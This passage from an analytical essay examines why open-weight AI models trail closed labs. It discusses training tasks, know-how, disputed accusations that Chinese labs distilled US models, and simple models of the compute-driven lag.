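Besides a shortage of tasks, another possible explanation is that professional work often involves long documents, which open-weight models handle less well. In a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%.

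Lambert expects the closed labs' advantage in tasks to grow. People use Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for their jobs, which gives those companies a steady supply of realistic tasks and signs of whether the agent succeeded. Interconnects calls this the first clear technical area in which closed labs can dominate. The forecast has a precedent in InstructGPT, which probably owed part of its advantage over models tuned on public collections to prompts from OpenAI's customers. University groups have no such source, but open-weight developers with popular products can gather similar material. Moonshot, for example, says it has customers in more than 200 countries and regions.

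### Know-how

A team's experience also affects how quickly it can reproduce a model. Cottier estimates that developing the missing code for GPT-3 would have taken EleutherAI about four times as long as Meta. Published code does not close all of that gap. A researcher at an AI safety lab told Cottier that every company's hardware is somewhat different and that training has to be designed around it.

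The problems that stop a training run often appear only at full scale or after weeks of training. In July 2026, for example, 18 months after DeepSeek published R1's recipe, Tang and colleagues described the numerical mismatch behind their training collapses. Few developers publish records of these problems. Lambert's October lecture links to Meta's 2022 OPT logbook but to none for any later model.

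Know-how also spreads through personal contact. Lambert writes that it is accepted in Silicon Valley for employees of rival labs to chat with friends about their models' technical secrets. He says Chinese labs build openly on each other's published work, which he considers a great advantage because good methods become standard faster. Z.ai, for example, adopted DeepSeek's attention method in 135 days. A group outside both circles has only the papers to work from. Lambert also sees a general lack of post-training recipes as good as those the leading labs use, especially for adapting a model to a specialized job that no academic benchmark covers.

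### Access to a rival's outputs

A group that lacks tasks, data or know-how can partly make up for this by training on a stronger model's outputs, especially if they include its reasoning. This is one reason closed labs hide the reasoning. It also explains why R1, whose reasoning was visible, had imitators within weeks, while nobody could copy o1's hidden traces.

In their terms of use, leading US developers also forbid rivals to train on their models' outputs. In 2026 several of these developers, and then the US government, accused Chinese companies of doing so on a large scale.

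In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms and its rules on which countries may use Claude. Anthropic called distillation a legitimate technique in general, but said rivals were using it to acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them.

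In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to US senators, blaming Alibaba's Qwen lab for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, covered the letter for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called such claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

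Kimi K3 brought the White House into the dispute on 22 July, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling US models, including Claude Fable 5. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who pointed out that Fable had gone public on 1 July, two weeks before K3. Outside experts wrote on X that the officials had not justified their claims and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Huang had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its original design. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and was sharply critical of K3's open release, conceded that distillation could not explain the model's performance.

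Xian's argument is sound but limited. The dates rule out Fable 5 as the source of K3's basic ability, because nobody pretrains a model of 2.8 trillion parameters in two weeks, or in the slightly longer time since Fable 5 first appeared in June. But fine-tuning on another model's outputs takes days, so Fable 5 could have made a smaller contribution. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

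On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy, that it significantly shortened their development, and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also said DeepSeek had used distillation to train V3 and R1. This goes further than the earlier suspicions about OpenAI's outputs and contradicts what DeepSeek told Nature's referees about R1's reasoning.

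China's foreign ministry urged the US to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately comment. China's commerce ministry replied that developers everywhere, including US companies, use distillation, and that China would retaliate if the US acted against its firms, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). Beijing had made a counter-accusation in July that US firms trained models on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

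OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which said the company had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which could help others reproduce their abilities. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) names Moonshot as the company OpenAI blamed. OpenAI first saw the activity in the first week of July, days before K3's launch, so it can have contributed little to that model.

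### How much distillation could explain

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation matters to China's AI industry. As a rough estimate, if each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February post produced 1,000 tokens, the total across three companies was 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base. At 6,000 tokens each, the average length of R1's responses, it would be about 0.6%.

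The text was far too little to replace pretraining but easily enough for post-training, since 16 billion tokens is more than the entire OpenThoughts 3 dataset. Volume also isn't a good guide to value, as LIMO's 817 examples showed. If true, the accusations would explain how some Chinese labs shortened post-training, but not the quality of their base models.

Lambert's view has shifted somewhat. In February he thought that constant distillation from the best closed models probably explained much of open models' ability to keep up, but that it was becoming less relevant as models learned more from their own practice in reinforcement learning. By midyear he wrote that distillation was "not a panacea" and that new restrictions on it would not decide how far behind open models are. The agencies make the much stronger claim that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy, which the public figures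 don't establish.

### Why more computing has not widened the gap

Lambert finds it surprising that the closed labs have not pulled further ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have far more computing power for training and research than any open-weight developer, as well as more purchased data and more users. He suggests this may be because each equal step up in quality takes several times as much computing power as the one before.

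A simple model shows how far that explanation reaches. Suppose a model's score is

S = a log C

where C is the computing behind it, counting better methods as extra computing. If the leader has R times as much as the follower, and both grow by a factor g each year, then

gap in score = a log R

lag in years = log R / log g

Neither depends on the date, so on this model a constant advantage in computing produces a constant gap between a rich lab and a poorer one. The gap widens only if R, the size of that advantage, grows.

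The length of the lag is harder to explain, because followers do better than their computing alone would predict. If the leader had ten times a follower's computing and computing grew threefold a year, the leader would be 2.1 years ahead. Estimates for late 2026 run from three to eight months, which at the same growth rate corresponds to a computing advantage of only 1.3 to 2.1 times. The tenfold advantage and threefold growth are made-up inputs, but even tenfold growth a year would leave a lag of 12 months.

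Published methods, more efficient training and distillation can each explain some of the difference, and tuning toward well-known tests probably explains some too. Lambert says Chinese open-weight labs focus a little more on benchmark scores than comparable US labs, partly because investors watch the scores. He also finds closed models more robust in use than open ones with similar scores. In the 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was longer on private tests and had grown since January 2025. Part of his surprise therefore comes from looking at public benchmarks, where the gap is smallest.

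Mozilla's figures point the other way. Using data from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, it estimated that the task length open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. A closed model can currently manage tasks about 1.74 times as long. If both trends held, open models would draw level in

log₂ 1.74 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

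Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and small changes in either doubling time would move the date by years. The calculation is better evidence that the gap was not widening quickly than that it is about to close. Lambert still expects the American closed labs to draw clearly ahead.

### What money, staff and automation could shorten

The causes of delay differ in how they respond to extra resources.

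| Part of the lag | What could shorten it | What would be left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing a result and deciding to act | Closer attention, a budget approved in advance | Very little |
| Getting chips | Money, where chips are for sale | Delivery times and export restrictions |
| Filling gaps in a published recipe | Engineers or AI agents running many small tests at once | Faults that appear only in long or full-size runs |
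| Building tasks and checks | Staff, contractors or AI agents | Access to real customers' work |
| Training | More chips, up to a point | Steps and runs that must follow one another |
| Publishing | A decision | Very little |

Automated research would help most where the work consists of reading, coding and small experiments that can run side by side. If everything except a stretch of s days goes f times as fast, a lag of L days becomes

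s + (L − s) / f

OPT's final training run accounted for 62 days of its 700-day lag behind GPT-3. Running it ten times as fast would have cut the lag only to 644 days, while doing everything else ten times as fast would have cut it to 126.

As the other parts of reproduction get faster, the training run takes up a larger share of the time. Extra chips can shorten it only up to a point. The 49-day pretraining run would take 12 days on 8,000 chips if the work divided perfectly, but in practice it would take longer, because chips spend more time waiting for each other as their number grows. Reinforcement learning is harder to divide, because the model has to generate new responses after each update. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps took 198 hours, or about 69 seconds each. More chips let the model generate more responses at once, but it still generates each response one token at a time.

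A training run may also have to wait for an earlier one to finish. R1's training needed examples written by the finished R1-Zero, and Meta's engineers designed their final run after watching the previous one fail. Three 49-day runs in sequence would take almost five months, even with no time lost between them. Smaller trial runs can reduce the number of full runs needed, but Meta, Tang and colleagues, and DeepSeek all met problems that their trials had not shown.

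The training and data generation in DeepSeek's cost table for R1 total 147,000 chip-hours, or 12 days on its 512 chips, which suggests how short the fixed part of a reproduction can be. Yet no full rerun has appeared after more than 22 months, partly because other labs lack DeepSeek's data and probably also because a lab with 512 spare chips has more to gain from building a better model.
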